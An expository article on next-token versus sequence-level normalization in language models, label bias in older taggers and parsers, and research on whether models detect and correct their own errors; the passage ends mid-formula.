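# Next-token normalization and whether language models can register their own mistakes

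## Normalizing at each token and normalizing over whole sequences

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all widely used models do this one token, or small piece of text, at a time. The network computes a score for every token that could come next, and a fixed formula turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. This last step is called next-token normalization, and machine learning researchers have long disagreed about its consequences. Because the probabilities sum to one at every step, whatever the earlier text was like, some researchers infer that such a model cannot register that a text as a whole has gone wrong, and that a model giving a single score to a complete text would do better and be easier to oversee. Whether this follows depends first on what normalization does to a score.

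### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. The prompt and the tokens written so far make up the prefix. As Aboulalaâ explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the network compresses the prefix into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and holds another vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, or raw score, it multiplies the prefix's vector by the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the products.

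A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{s(v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u)}}$$

Here *s(v)* is the logit of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are always positive, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to all of them multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. For example, two candidates with logits 3 and 0 get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and so do two candidates with logits −7 and −10. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) uses this property in a proof to show that logits and log-probabilities are interchangeable.

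By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, including a special token that marks the end. In the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), the two-word text "The best" has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22, or about 0.001, where the last factor is the probability of stopping after "best". A model that scores sequences by this product is called autoregressive.

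Training adjusts the network so that real text gets a high probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and each term is the log-probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the true prefix from the data. Using the true prefix rather than the model's own guesses is called teacher forcing. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that it follows directly from the chain rule, because the log-probability of a sequence involves only that sequence's own prefixes. Teacher forcing also makes training fast, because the whole text is available from the start and a transformer, the standard architecture, can compute its predictions for every position in one pass, as Dai and Du note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026).

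### Choosing the words

A trained model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule is needed to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. By the chain rule, sampling every token this way makes the finished text an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole sequences, even though each step draws only one token. In practice, people adjust the probabilities before sampling. They may keep only the *k* most probable tokens (top-*k*) or the smallest set that holds, say, 90% of the probability (top-*p*). They may also divide all the logits by a number called the temperature, where values below one shift probability toward the likeliest tokens.

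Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a toy example with two tokens, a and b, and texts two tokens long. The sequence ab has probability 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa has 0. (The printed figures sum to 0.90, but this error does not affect the comparison.) Greedy decoding starts with b, because the sequences that begin with b have a total probability of 0.50, against 0.40 for those that begin with a. It therefore produces a sequence with probability 0.25.

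Beam search is the usual remedy. It keeps the *k* most probable partial sequences, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps the best *k*. With a beam of two, both a and b survive the first step and the search finds ab. A beam of one is greedy decoding, and a wide enough beam always finds the model's most probable sequence. But *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which wider beams made the output worse, often by making it repetitive. Beam search also doesn't change the model's probabilities. It looks further ahead than greedy decoding, but it still ranks sequences by probabilities that were normalized one token at a time.

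### Two ways to divide

The alternative is to add up the raw scores along a whole sequence and normalize once, at the end. Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, set the two formulas next to each other in work on parsers, programs that recover the grammatical structure of a sentence. With *y* for a sequence and *s* for the score of each token after its prefix, local normalization is on the left and global normalization on the right:

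$$p_L(y) = \frac{\exp \sum_t s(y_{<t}, y_t)}{\prod_t Z_L(y_{<t})} \qquad\qquad p_G(y) = \frac{\exp \sum_t s(y_{<t}, y_t)}{Z_G}$$

The numerators are identical. Below the line on the left stands a product of local normalizers, one per step, each the sum of exponentiated scores over the candidate next tokens:

$$Z_L(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v} \exp s(y_{<t}, v)$$

On the right there is one global normalizer, which sums over every possible sequence:

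$$Z_G = \sum_{y'} \exp \sum_t s(y'_{<t}, y'_t)$$

Both kinds also go by the name of partition function, a term from physics.

A small example shows how much the results can differ. There are two tokens, a and b, and every text is exactly two tokens long. As the first token, a scores 1 and b scores 0. After a, both tokens score 0. After b, token a scores 3 and token b scores 0.

| Sequence | Total score | Exponentiated | Probability, local | Probability, global |
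|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| ab | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| ba | 3 | 20.09 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| bb | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Under local normalization, the first token is b with probability 1/(*e* + 1), or 0.27. Under global normalization, the two sequences that begin with b account for 21.09 of the total of 26.52 over all four sequences, which gives b a probability of 0.80. The scores are the same in both columns, and the difference comes entirely from what follows b. Under local normalization, the high score of 3 at the second step only determines how the 0.27 already given to b is split between ba and bb, so even raising it to 30 cannot push ba above 0.27. Under global normalization, the same score counts towards the whole sequence, so it also raises the probability that the first token is b.

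The local normalizers multiply to 7.4 along either sequence that starts with a, and to 78.4 along those that start with b. Local normalization therefore divides the sequences with the promising continuation by a number about ten times as large. The two methods agree only if the product of the per-step normalizers is the same for every sequence. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this fact in a short proof. Blondel and colleagues show that the methods can also be made to agree by adding to each score a look-ahead term for what may follow.

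The two ways of normalizing also give different results whenever someone sharpens the output of an ordinary trained model. Low temperature raises each next-token probability to a power and renormalizes at every step. The alternative is to raise the probability of each complete sequence to that power and renormalize once. In an example from Karan and Du, squaring per token favours b as the opening by 0.25 to 0.16, while squaring whole sequences favours a by 0.16 to 0.125, because a leads to one likely continuation and b to two less likely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a model opens with a guess 60% of the time and with a plan 40% of the time, though planning leads to better complete answers. Sharpening each token to the fourth power raises the guess to 84%, while sharpening whole sequences favours the plan.

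Global normalization does not necessarily give better text. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built globally normalized versions of top-*k* and top-*p* and ran them on Pythia, a family of small open models. They proved that the difference between the local and global distributions can grow in proportion to the length of the text. In most of their settings, the global version scored worse on a measure of how closely the output resembles human writing, and the local version gave longer and less repetitive text. Resemblance to web pages is a poor measure of whether an argument is right, and the largest of these models had only 2.8 billion parameters. Still, the distortion from local normalization seems to have helped in these experiments.

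### The price of the global sum

Almost everyone normalizes locally because it takes far less computation. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a text of *T* tokens, local normalization sums *V* terms at each of *T* steps, while the global normalizer sums *V* to the power *T* terms. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 20 tokens, about one long sentence, that is a million terms against about 10<sup>94</sup>. Miranda (2026), in a draft post called *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the choice to paying off a debt in small instalments or in a single balloon payment. Critics of local normalization argue that errors compound because the model commits to one token at a time.

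Researchers who want the global version have to approximate it. Andor and colleagues replaced the sum over all sequences with a sum over those in the beam. Gareev and colleagues avoided the sum with a Markov chain method that proposes complete texts and accepts or rejects each by comparing its unnormalized score with that of the last accepted text. For each setting, they had to generate 100,000 texts to obtain 200.

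The score of a sequence doesn't have to be a sum of token scores, as it has been so far. An energy-based model assigns each whole sequence one number, its energy, where lower means a better fit. The probability of a sequence is the exponential of its negative energy, divided by the global normalizer. In the example above, the energies are −1, −1, −3 and 0, which are the total scores with the sign flipped. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* defines an energy function as any map from strings to real numbers, so any network that takes in a sequence and outputs a number qualifies, from a two-layer network to a full transformer. The function doesn't have to be a network. Miranda's hand-built example is the checker of the proof assistant Lean, with energy zero for a valid proof and infinite energy for an invalid one.

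An energy is not a probability, but two complete texts can be compared without the normalizer, because it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, ba is *e*², or 7.4, times as probable as aa, whatever the energies of the other two sequences. Generating text does require the normalizer, because choosing the first token correctly depends on a sum over everything that could follow it. Dai and Du describe an autoregressive model as one that learns an estimate of that sum directly and never computes it. Such a model can be sampled exactly in a single pass and trained exactly on the likelihood of the data, but it lacks the single energy function from which all its next-token probabilities would otherwise derive.

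### What each step discards

Adding the same constant to all the logits does not change the softmax's output. In the four-sequence example, suppose we subtract 10 from both scores after b, as if to mark everything that follows b as bad. Under global normalization, the probability of starting with b falls from 0.80 to about 0.0002. Under local normalization, it stays at 0.27, and the tokens after b keep their probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, because the penalty scales the numerator and the normalizer by the same factor, which cancels when we divide.

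*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* describes a locally normalized model as a tree that branches at every token, with the probabilities of the branches out of each point summing to one. This is true even when the prefix contains a false premise, a calculation error or a contradiction of its own first line.

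## What it means for a model to register its own mistake

Next-token probabilities always sum to one, but something else in the model or its output may still differ between a true prefix and a false one. Researchers look for that difference in several places. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues that the term "self-correction" conflates several abilities, of which detecting an error is only one. "Registering" a mistake is just as loose a term and can mean at least five things.

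Suppose a model is working through a word problem about crates and writes "17 × 24 = 418". The right product is 408.

| Sense | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Low probability | The finished text has a low probability under the model. |
| Shift | Words such as "wait" or "no" become more likely as the next token. |
| Readability | A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, can tell that the line is wrong. |
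| Use | That information affects later tokens, so that the model goes on to calculate with 408, for example. |
| Report | When someone asks whether the line is right, the model answers that it is not. |

### How the five come apart

Anyone with access to the model can calculate that a text has low probability, but that low probability need not affect what the model writes next. A model trained on newspapers and encyclopedias may give "418" a probability of one in a thousand. If the sampler draws it anyway, the most likely next token may still be a full stop, because printed text rarely includes a correction right after an error.

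A shift toward correction may be unrelated to whether the model has made an error. For example, a model might learn to write "Wait, let me check" after every calculation. "Wait" would then be as likely after the correct product, 408, as after the incorrect 418, and a probe might find nothing that separates the two. If "wait" became likelier only after wrong products, a probe trained on the prefix's vector could detect the error, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that same vector.

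Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on what the model does. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. At some positions after the answer, probes could predict whether the model would reject it. When the researchers obscured the answer, the model could no longer spot its errors. Restoring the original activations at those positions alone did not bring the ability back.

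The same experiment shows use without report. When asked, Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, but on a second attempt it changed 27% of the ones it had endorsed, and about a third of its changed answers were right. It almost never changed an answer that was initially right, so the invitation to try again can't fully explain the changes.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models, which work through a problem in text before answering. On grade-school mathematics, the models reached the right answer while leaving the error uncorrected in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Nobody asked the models about the error, so their failure to mention it isn't a denial. The result is also uncertain evidence that they registered the error, because a model that had memorized the answers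 would produce the same pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where models silently corrected their own mistakes, and found none except where the model had probably seen the question in training.

A model can also register a mistake in a later one of the five senses without doing so in an earlier one. In *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recover from errors, the open model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs in one condition and corrected it in none. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that appending the word "Wait" after an error raised the score on one set of problems from about 0.50 to 0.96, and on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from about 0.18 to 0.80. The models could often correct the error once someone had supplied the word, but they were much less likely to begin a correction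 on their own.

### Improbable and false

Low probability causes the most confusion of the five, because it measures how poorly a text fits the training data, whether or not the text is true. The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, but many people believe it is, so a model that has learned to match the web may well give that claim a high probability. The thousandth prime number is 7,919, but a model that hasn't memorized this will give the correct digits a low probability.

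Taking the negative logarithm of the probability and calling it an energy, as *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) does, doesn't change this. The paper describes low-energy responses as "more natural under the learned distribution". Probability also falls with length, because each further token multiplies it by a number below one, so a long, careful, true response is usually less probable than a short false one. The paper suggests averaging over tokens to compare responses of different lengths. This removes most of the length penalty, but the average still measures only how natural the wording is.

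*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) builds this confusion into its measure of error. It defines the "cognitive perturbation" at each token as the log-probability of the most probable token minus that of the token the model wrote. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.6 and the sampler drew one with 0.1, the perturbation is about 1.8. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the perturbation is always zero. A model that repeats the myth about the Great Wall because each token was the most probable one therefore makes no error by this measure.

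Global normalization would not help with the myth, because training on the same text would still reward the model for matching it, myths included. The proof checker Lean, Miranda's example of a hand-built energy function, does separate valid proofs from invalid ones, because its programmers wrote the rules of logic into it. Without those rules, scoring the whole proof at once would have achieved little.

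### Local slips and global errors

The error in "17 × 24 = 418" is local. A reader who reaches 418 already has enough information to see that it is wrong, and a good model would have given it a low probability at that point. With a global error, each token looks acceptable when it is written, and the mistake shows only in the whole sequence.

A proof might state in its second line that a number *n* is even, continue for twenty more lines, each plausible given the one before, and conclude in the last that *n* is 15. In *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), Logical Intelligence, a company that builds energy-based models, says that planning has the same problem, because many next steps look reasonable and it becomes clear too late which of them kept the whole plan valid.

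When the model writes the last line, the second is still in its prefix, so it can in principle detect the clash and give "15" a low probability. But if the second line is the mistake and 15 is correct, the low probability falls on the true line, while the false one keeps the probability it had when the model wrote it. A score for the whole proof could count against both lines together, although a single number would not by itself show which one is wrong.

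### Confidence from one signal or two

Psychologists studied a version of this problem in people long before large language models existed. People are often aware of their mistakes even without feedback, as Yeung and Summerfield (2012) note in their review *Metacognition in human decision-making*. A theory of confidence has to explain how someone who has just chosen an answer can then judge it wrong.

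Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of this. A person has to decide whether a pattern is moving left or right. Call the true direction *d*, with −1 for left and 1 for right. The person receives a noisy internal signal *X*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *d* and variance *σ*², and answers "right" whenever *X* is above zero. In the first-order model, confidence comes from the same *X*. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

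$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

This confidence never falls below 0.5. Suppose the pattern moves left but noise produces a signal of 0.05. The person wrongly answers "right" and, with *σ* equal to 1, has a confidence of 0.52. Any signal that favoured "left" would have changed the answer as well as the confidence, so the person can be unsure but can never conclude that the other answer was better.

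In the postdecisional model, evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If a second sample of −1.2 arrives, the two samples add up to −1.15 and confidence in "right" drops to 0.09, so the person has good reason to think the answer was wrong. Yeung and Summerfield likewise trace both confidence and error detection to processing that continues after a decision.

In the second-order model, the choice and the confidence judgement use separate noisy signals that are partly correlated. In this model, people judge their own choices much as they would judge someone else's, by combining their own view of the pattern with the direction chosen, so the choice itself counts as evidence. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, a confidence signal of zero, which favours neither direction, still yields a confidence of about 0.7 because the choices are usually correct. *Action information contributes to metacognitive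 decision-making* supports this part of the model with two experiments in which people judged their own accuracy better when they had information about their own response. If the two signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one and can no longer detect errors.

Kumaran and colleagues apply the framework to language models, taking the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens as the first-order signal. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so no other token can score higher on this signal.

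The parallel is imperfect because first-order confidence in a choice between two options cannot fall below 0.5, whereas a model with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens may give its most likely token a probability of only 0.1. A probability that low suggests that the answer is wrong or that there are many ways to phrase it. Confidence can be lower still with sampling, which can select a token that the model ranked well below its most likely one. A second-order signal would have to draw on something other than the probabilities that produced the answer, and Kumaran and colleagues report evidence of such a signal at the token just after the answer.

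### The argument against next-token normalization

The argument that next-token models can't register their mistakes has four premises:

1. After any prefix, the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one.
2. Later evidence therefore cannot lower the probability that the model has already given to a prefix.
3. Training shows the model only prefixes from the data, and not the ones it will produce itself.
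4. What the output probabilities cannot express, the model does not represent.

The conclusion is that a locally normalized model cannot register global errors, and that a globally normalized model would.

Recent papers assert parts of this. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) write in *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* that local normalization "does not explicitly encourage global consistency or logical coherence". This claim is too weak for the argument, since a model may learn something that its training doesn't explicitly encourage. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They argue that because training always supplies a correct prefix, "the model never learns to recover from failure", and when its own text drifts, it continues without recognizing the error. But they attribute this to the training, not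 the softmax. They propose giving more weight in training to tokens that bring a text back on course, which leaves local normalization in place.

Premise 1 is true by construction. Premise 2 is the idea behind label bias, a known weakness of locally normalized models that see only part of their input. Label bias concerns probabilities, and it is easy to confuse with a complaint about text. Wang and colleagues object that a model cannot undo an early error, because every token it writes stays in the prefix. That is true of ordinary generation, but the model can still write "that was wrong" a line later. Their remedy is to erase and rewrite stretches of text where the next-token probabilities are unusually spread out or unstable. This can work only if those probabilities carry some sign of error, even though they sum to one.

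Premise 3 depends on the training data and method. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that an early error leads to later predictions from distributions "the model was rarely trained on". The difference between "rarely" and "never" matters because people also make mistakes in writing and sometimes correct them on the page.

Premise 4 extends the argument from the model's probabilities to its internal state, and arithmetic can't establish that step. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the prefix's vector could contain a component that raises or lowers all the logits together. A probe could read this component even though it never affects the output probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models carry information about their errors in this or any other form. If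 they do, a model could register its errors in one of the other senses even while premises 1 and 2 limit what the probability of a finished text reveals.

The second half of the conclusion, that a globally normalized model would do better, needs separate support. Logical Intelligence asserts it as a commercial claim. The company says its model Kona gives a reasoning trace a high energy when "something is broken" and can identify the step that introduced a contradiction, but its statement reports no experiment that tests this. Miranda warns that people often confuse the complaint about compounding errors with the separate claim about normalization.

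Dai and Du use the chain rule to rewrite any energy-based model over a finite vocabulary exactly as a product of next-token probabilities, though each of those probabilities may be very hard to compute. Global models therefore can't define distributions that are beyond next-token models, so any advantage would have to come from what they learn in practice or from having an explicit energy to inspect.

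## Label bias

When Dai and Du rewrite an energy-based model as a product of next-token probabilities, each probability may depend on everything the energy depends on. Older sequence models, by contrast, labelled a sentence or a recording from left to right and scored each label before reading the rest of the input. Local normalization limits which distributions these models can express, and the resulting weakness is called label bias. It is the best-studied form of premise 2, that later evidence cannot lower the probability a model has already given to a prefix.

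### Conservation of score mass

Léon Bottou described the problem in his 1991 doctoral thesis on neural networks and speech recognition. *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) named it label bias and took the phrase "conservation of score mass" from Bottou. The models the paper criticized move through a chain of states, with one state for each grammatical tag, for example. At each step, the model uses its current state and the current input to divide a total probability of one among the possible next states. The best-known model of this type is the maximum entropy Markov model, or MEMM. All the probability that reaches a state must pass to its successors, so the input can change how it is divided among them but not the total.

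Label bias is most extreme in a state with only one successor. Lafferty and colleagues use the example of a model that has to tell "rib" from "rob". After reading the *r*, it splits its probability between two branches, one for each word, and each branch is a single path from there. If the next letter is *i*, the only successor on the "rib" branch gets a probability of one, but so does the only successor on the "rob" branch, even though that state almost never occurred with an *i* in training. After three letters the two words are as likely as they were after the first, so the model has in effect ignored the only letter that distinguishes them. If "rob" was slightly more common in the training data, the model chooses "rob" every time. A state with several successors has a milder form of the same problem whenever one of them is nearly certain regardless of the input.

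To test this, Lafferty and colleagues generated noisy data from the same small network, in which each state produced its proper letter 29 times out of 32. After training on 2,000 examples, the MEMM had an error rate of 42%, not much better than guessing. Their alternative, the conditional random field (CRF), had an error rate of 4.6%.

A CRF uses global normalization, dividing each label sequence's score by the sum of the scores of all the label sequences that the input could have. A bad match between *o* and *i* lowers the score of the entire "rob" path, and no later division restores it. The global sum is practical to compute because each score involves only two neighbouring labels. A program can go through the sentence keeping one running total per label, so with 45 grammatical tags each extra word requires about 2,000 multiplications. A transformer's scores depend on the entire prefix,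 which rules out this shortcut.

The gain was much smaller on real text. When the researchers had the models tag newspaper text with parts of speech, the MEMM got 6.37% of words wrong and the CRF 5.55%. Adding a few spelling features, such as whether a word ends in "-ing", lowered the error rate to 4.81% for the MEMM and 4.27% for the CRF. The spelling features therefore helped the locally normalized MEMM more than global normalization would have.

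Bottou had already discussed a remedy that keeps local normalization. It merges the two branches until the letter that tells them apart arrives. This works for "rib" and "rob", but Lafferty and colleagues warn that in larger models it can make the number of states explode and is sometimes impossible.

### Two taggings that can't both be likely

Andor and colleagues proved a theorem about the problem using an example with only two sentences. The input a b c always has the tags A B C, and the input a b e always has the tags A D E. The letter b is ambiguous until the next letter appears, much as "duck" in "I saw her duck" could be a noun or a verb depending on the word that follows. The model has to score each tag from the input so far.

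Under local normalization, the probabilities of the two correct taggings are

$$p_L(\text{ABC} \mid \text{abc}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a}) \; p(\text{B} \mid \text{A, ab}) \; p(\text{C} \mid \text{AB, abc})$$

$$p_L(\text{ADE} \mid \text{abe}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a}) \; p(\text{D} \mid \text{A, ab}) \; p(\text{E} \mid \text{AD, abe})$$

The middle factors come from the same distribution, because in both sentences the model has written A and read a b. The probabilities of B and D therefore sum to at most one. None of the other factors can exceed one, so the two products can't sum to more than one either. A model that splits evenly between B and D gives each correct answer at most 0.5. If it gives B 0.9, the correct answers can get at most 0.9 for the first sentence and 0.1 for the second. A larger network or more data would not help, since the bound holds for every scoring function with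 this restricted view. Beam search can't remove it either. With an even split on the input a b c, the wrong opening A D keeps its 0.5 after c arrives, however the model divides that 0.5 among the tags for c.

The global model in the proof adds a fixed amount α to a tagging's score for every pair of neighbouring tags that occurs in the data, and another α for every letter and tag that occur together. For the input a b c, the three best taggings score as follows.

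| Tags | Familiar tag pairs | Familiar letter–tag pairs | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 2 | 3 | 5α |
| A D E | 2 | 2 | 4α |
| A D C | 1 | 3 | 4α |

All other taggings score 3α or less. With α equal to 5, A B C has a probability of about 0.99. The example is symmetrical, so A D E has the same probability when the input is a b e, and the two probabilities add up to 1.97. Each approaches one as α grows.

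No individual score in this model depends on later letters. At b, the model scores B and D equally because the evidence so far doesn't distinguish them. The letter c then gives the path through B an advantage of α, which remains in the total because the model doesn't normalize scores at each step. The probability that the second tag is B therefore depends on the third letter.

The theorem covers models in which the score of each tag may depend only on the earlier tags and the input up to that point. Under that condition, local models can express only a strict subset of the distributions that global models can express. Any local model has a global equivalent, which uses the local model's log-probabilities as its scores, but the example shows that some global models have no local equivalent. Andor and colleagues credit the original proof to Smith and Johnson (2007).

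Without the condition, the result no longer holds. A tagger that can look one letter ahead sees c or e before it has to tag b, which removes the difficulty. But any fixed amount of look-ahead still fails on some input. A tagger that looks one letter ahead can't distinguish a b b c from a b b e when it tags the first b, and adding more b's causes the same problem for taggers that look further ahead. Only a local model that sees the entire input avoids the difficulty in general.

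### What it costs in practice

The same researchers measured the effect in a parser, which finds the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They first trained versions that could not look past the current word. The greedy local parser attached 76.96% of words correctly. Beam search raised this to 81.35%, and global normalization to 93.60%. When they let the parsers look ahead, the local one with beam search reached 93.07% and the global one 94.01%.

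Look-ahead thus shrank the advantage of global normalization from more than 12 points to less than one. Andor and colleagues suspect that label bias explains much of what remained. This is possible because their parser used the words around its current position, not the complete sentence. But the global parser also ran beam search during training, so it learned from both correct analyses and its own partly wrong ones. This helps with exposure bias, a separate problem, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

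In their sentence compression experiments, the model marks each word of a news sentence to keep or drop. With beam search, the local model sometimes dropped every word. For a sentence about the former Pakistani leader Pervez Musharraf, it assigned the empty compression a probability of 0.16, against 0.13 for the one that greedy decoding found. The search had worked properly, since the empty compression was more probable under the model. This probability was probably so high because, once the local model has dropped several words, dropping the next becomes nearly certain, so the remaining steps barely lower the probability of the whole sequence. The global model assigned the empty compression a probability below 0.0001. Over the whole test set, beam search with the local model slightly raised the share of compressions that exactly matched the reference, but it lowered the word-level score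 from 78.7 to 75.7. With global normalization, that score was 81.4.

Streaming speech recognition, which transcribes people while they are still talking, provides a cleaner test. In *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework*, Variani, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained four versions of the same 12-layer network on 960 hours of speech. Two versions received only the audio up to the current moment, and two received the whole recording. In each pair, one used local normalization and the other used global normalization. The researchers could compute the global normalizer exactly because the scores depended on only the last few letters.

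| Task | Input the model can use | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing (Andor and colleagues), words attached correctly | Up to the current word | 81.35% | 93.60% |
| | With look-ahead | 93.07% | 94.01% |
| Speech (Variani and colleagues), words transcribed wrongly | Up to the current moment | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| | Whole recording | 2.8% | 2.8% |

When the models had the whole recording, the type of normalization made no difference, as the theorem suggests. In streaming, global normalization closed about half of the gap to the models with the full recording. On a harder set of recordings it closed about a third, cutting the error rate from 11.0% to 9.5%, compared with 6.7% for models with the full recording. The transcript scored here is the best path over the complete recording, so later audio can still displace a word that ranked first early on. A captioning system that has to fix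 each word on the screen immediately would benefit less.

### Doubts about the diagnosis

A local model can make more errors than a global one for reasons other than label bias. In *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models*, Klein and Manning (2002) examined the errors of an MEMM part-of-speech tagger. If label bias caused these errors, the tagger should overuse tags whose successors are easy to predict, because those tags lose the least probability. Klein and Manning found no clear trend of this kind, and the slight trend they did find was in the opposite direction.

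They did find that the words often determined the tags so strongly that the model ignored the neighbouring tags. In "All the indexes dove", "All" should be tagged as a predeterminer, the class for words that come before a determiner such as "the", but on its own "All" is usually a determiner. Two determiners in a row are rare, which should have made the model less likely to choose that tag. But "the" was always a determiner in their example, so the model gave that tag a probability of one at the second word whatever tag came before it, and the rarity of the pair had no effect. The model gave the wrong tagging a probability of about 0.74 and the right one 0.27. A hidden Markov model, which also assigns probabilities to the words, gave the wrong tagging less than 0.01.

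Klein and Manning call this observation bias. To test for it, they hid every word that has only one possible tag but still gave the model the tag. The error rate fell from 10.8% to 9.5%, although removing information would normally raise it, and this closed more than half of the gap to the hidden Markov model. The result is evidence against the specific explanation based on states with few successors, but it doesn't rule out local normalization as the cause. In "rib" and "rob", the state leaves only one option for the next step, and in "All the", the word does. In both cases, normalization gives that option a probability of one, however badly it fits what came before.

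McCallum, who had helped introduce both MEMMs and CRFs, later worked with Sutton on a case where local training did better. In *Piecewise Training with Parameter Independence Diagrams* (2004), they trained a CRF in small pieces and normalized each piece separately. At finding names in news text, this model scored 90.47 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. The ordinary CRF scored 89.87 and the MEMM 88.90. In part-of-speech tagging, the piecewise model got 88.8% of words right and the other two got 88.1%. They trained the taggers on only 1,154 sentences, and they think the ordinary CRF overfitted, meaning that it learned accidents of the training data. With so little data, a model's ability to express more distributions also increases its risk of overfitting.

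The piecewise model also had a feature that MEMMs lack. For each possible previous label, its training included a "none of the above" outcome, which is correct when the previous label is wrong. Probability assigned to this outcome is unavailable to the ordinary successors, so the model can lower the probability of a bad path without global normalization. Andor and colleagues mention parsers built on a similar idea, which estimate after every decision whether the structure so far is correct. These parsers did considerably better than plain local ones, though not as well as the fully global parser. In both designs the probabilities still sum to one at each step, but one of the possible outcomes is that an earlier decision was wrong.

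### Models that see the whole prompt

A language model reads the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its answer, like the speech recognizer that hears the whole recording. The theorem therefore doesn't apply as far as the prompt is concerned, because local models that see all of the input can in principle express any distribution that global models can.

The tokens that the model writes are its own output, so they give it no new information from outside. In the earlier example, the proof calls *n* even and then concludes that it is 15. The premises that lead to 15 were already in the prompt when the model wrote "even", so the conclusion adds no new evidence against that word, whereas c is late evidence against the tag D. A model with accurate probabilities would have given "even" a very low probability and would have had nothing to correct later. Premise 2 is therefore true of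 the prompted model too, but it does harm only if the model failed to work out in advance what the premises in the prompt imply. Working that out may take a great deal of computation, and real models often fail at it, but the theorem about label bias does not show that this failure is unavoidable.

The theorem's condition does hold when input arrives while the model is producing output, as in live interpreting. A coding agent is in a similar position when it writes a function and then sees it fail a test. It can't lower the probability it already gave to the faulty code. No system can use a test result before the test is run, so global normalization could help here only with judging the code afterwards.

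Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, argues that label bias also affects models of plain text, which have no separate input. Ou trains a bigram model, in which each word depends only on the one before it, on the sentences "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and the ungrammatical "Alice like tea". The model then scores two new sentences, "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea". The first is grammatical and should be more probable. But "likes" never follows "Alice" in the training data, and "like" never follows "Tom", so the model gives both steps the same small probability ε. After either verb, "tea" is certain. Each name starts one of the three training sentences, so both new sentences have probability 0.33 × ε.

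A globally normalized model that uses the same word pairs as features gives log-probabilities of −7.06 for the correct sentence and −7.79 for the incorrect one, which makes the correct sentence about twice as probable. Ou concludes that local normalization caused the tie, but adds that the harm from label bias depends on the data and the model.

The value ε is a more likely cause. A bigram model needs some rule for pairs it has never seen, and this one gives them all the value ε. A common alternative is to make the value proportional to how often the second word occurs overall. Since "likes" appears twice in the data and "like" once, the correct sentence would then be twice as probable as the incorrect one. That is almost the same preference as the global model's, even though this model still normalizes at every word.

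Andor and colleagues also note that their theorem concerns conditional models, which predict an output from a given input, and that the results for joint models are "quite different". They cite earlier proofs that two standard kinds of grammar, one with global and one with local normalization, can express the same distributions over sentences. For word pairs the conversion takes one line. Write *s(u, v)* for the global score of word *v* after word *u*, and *β(u)* for the sum of the exponentiated scores of everything that can follow *u*. The local probabilities

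$$p(v \mid u) = \frac{e^{s(u,v)} \, \beta(v)}{\beta(u)}$$

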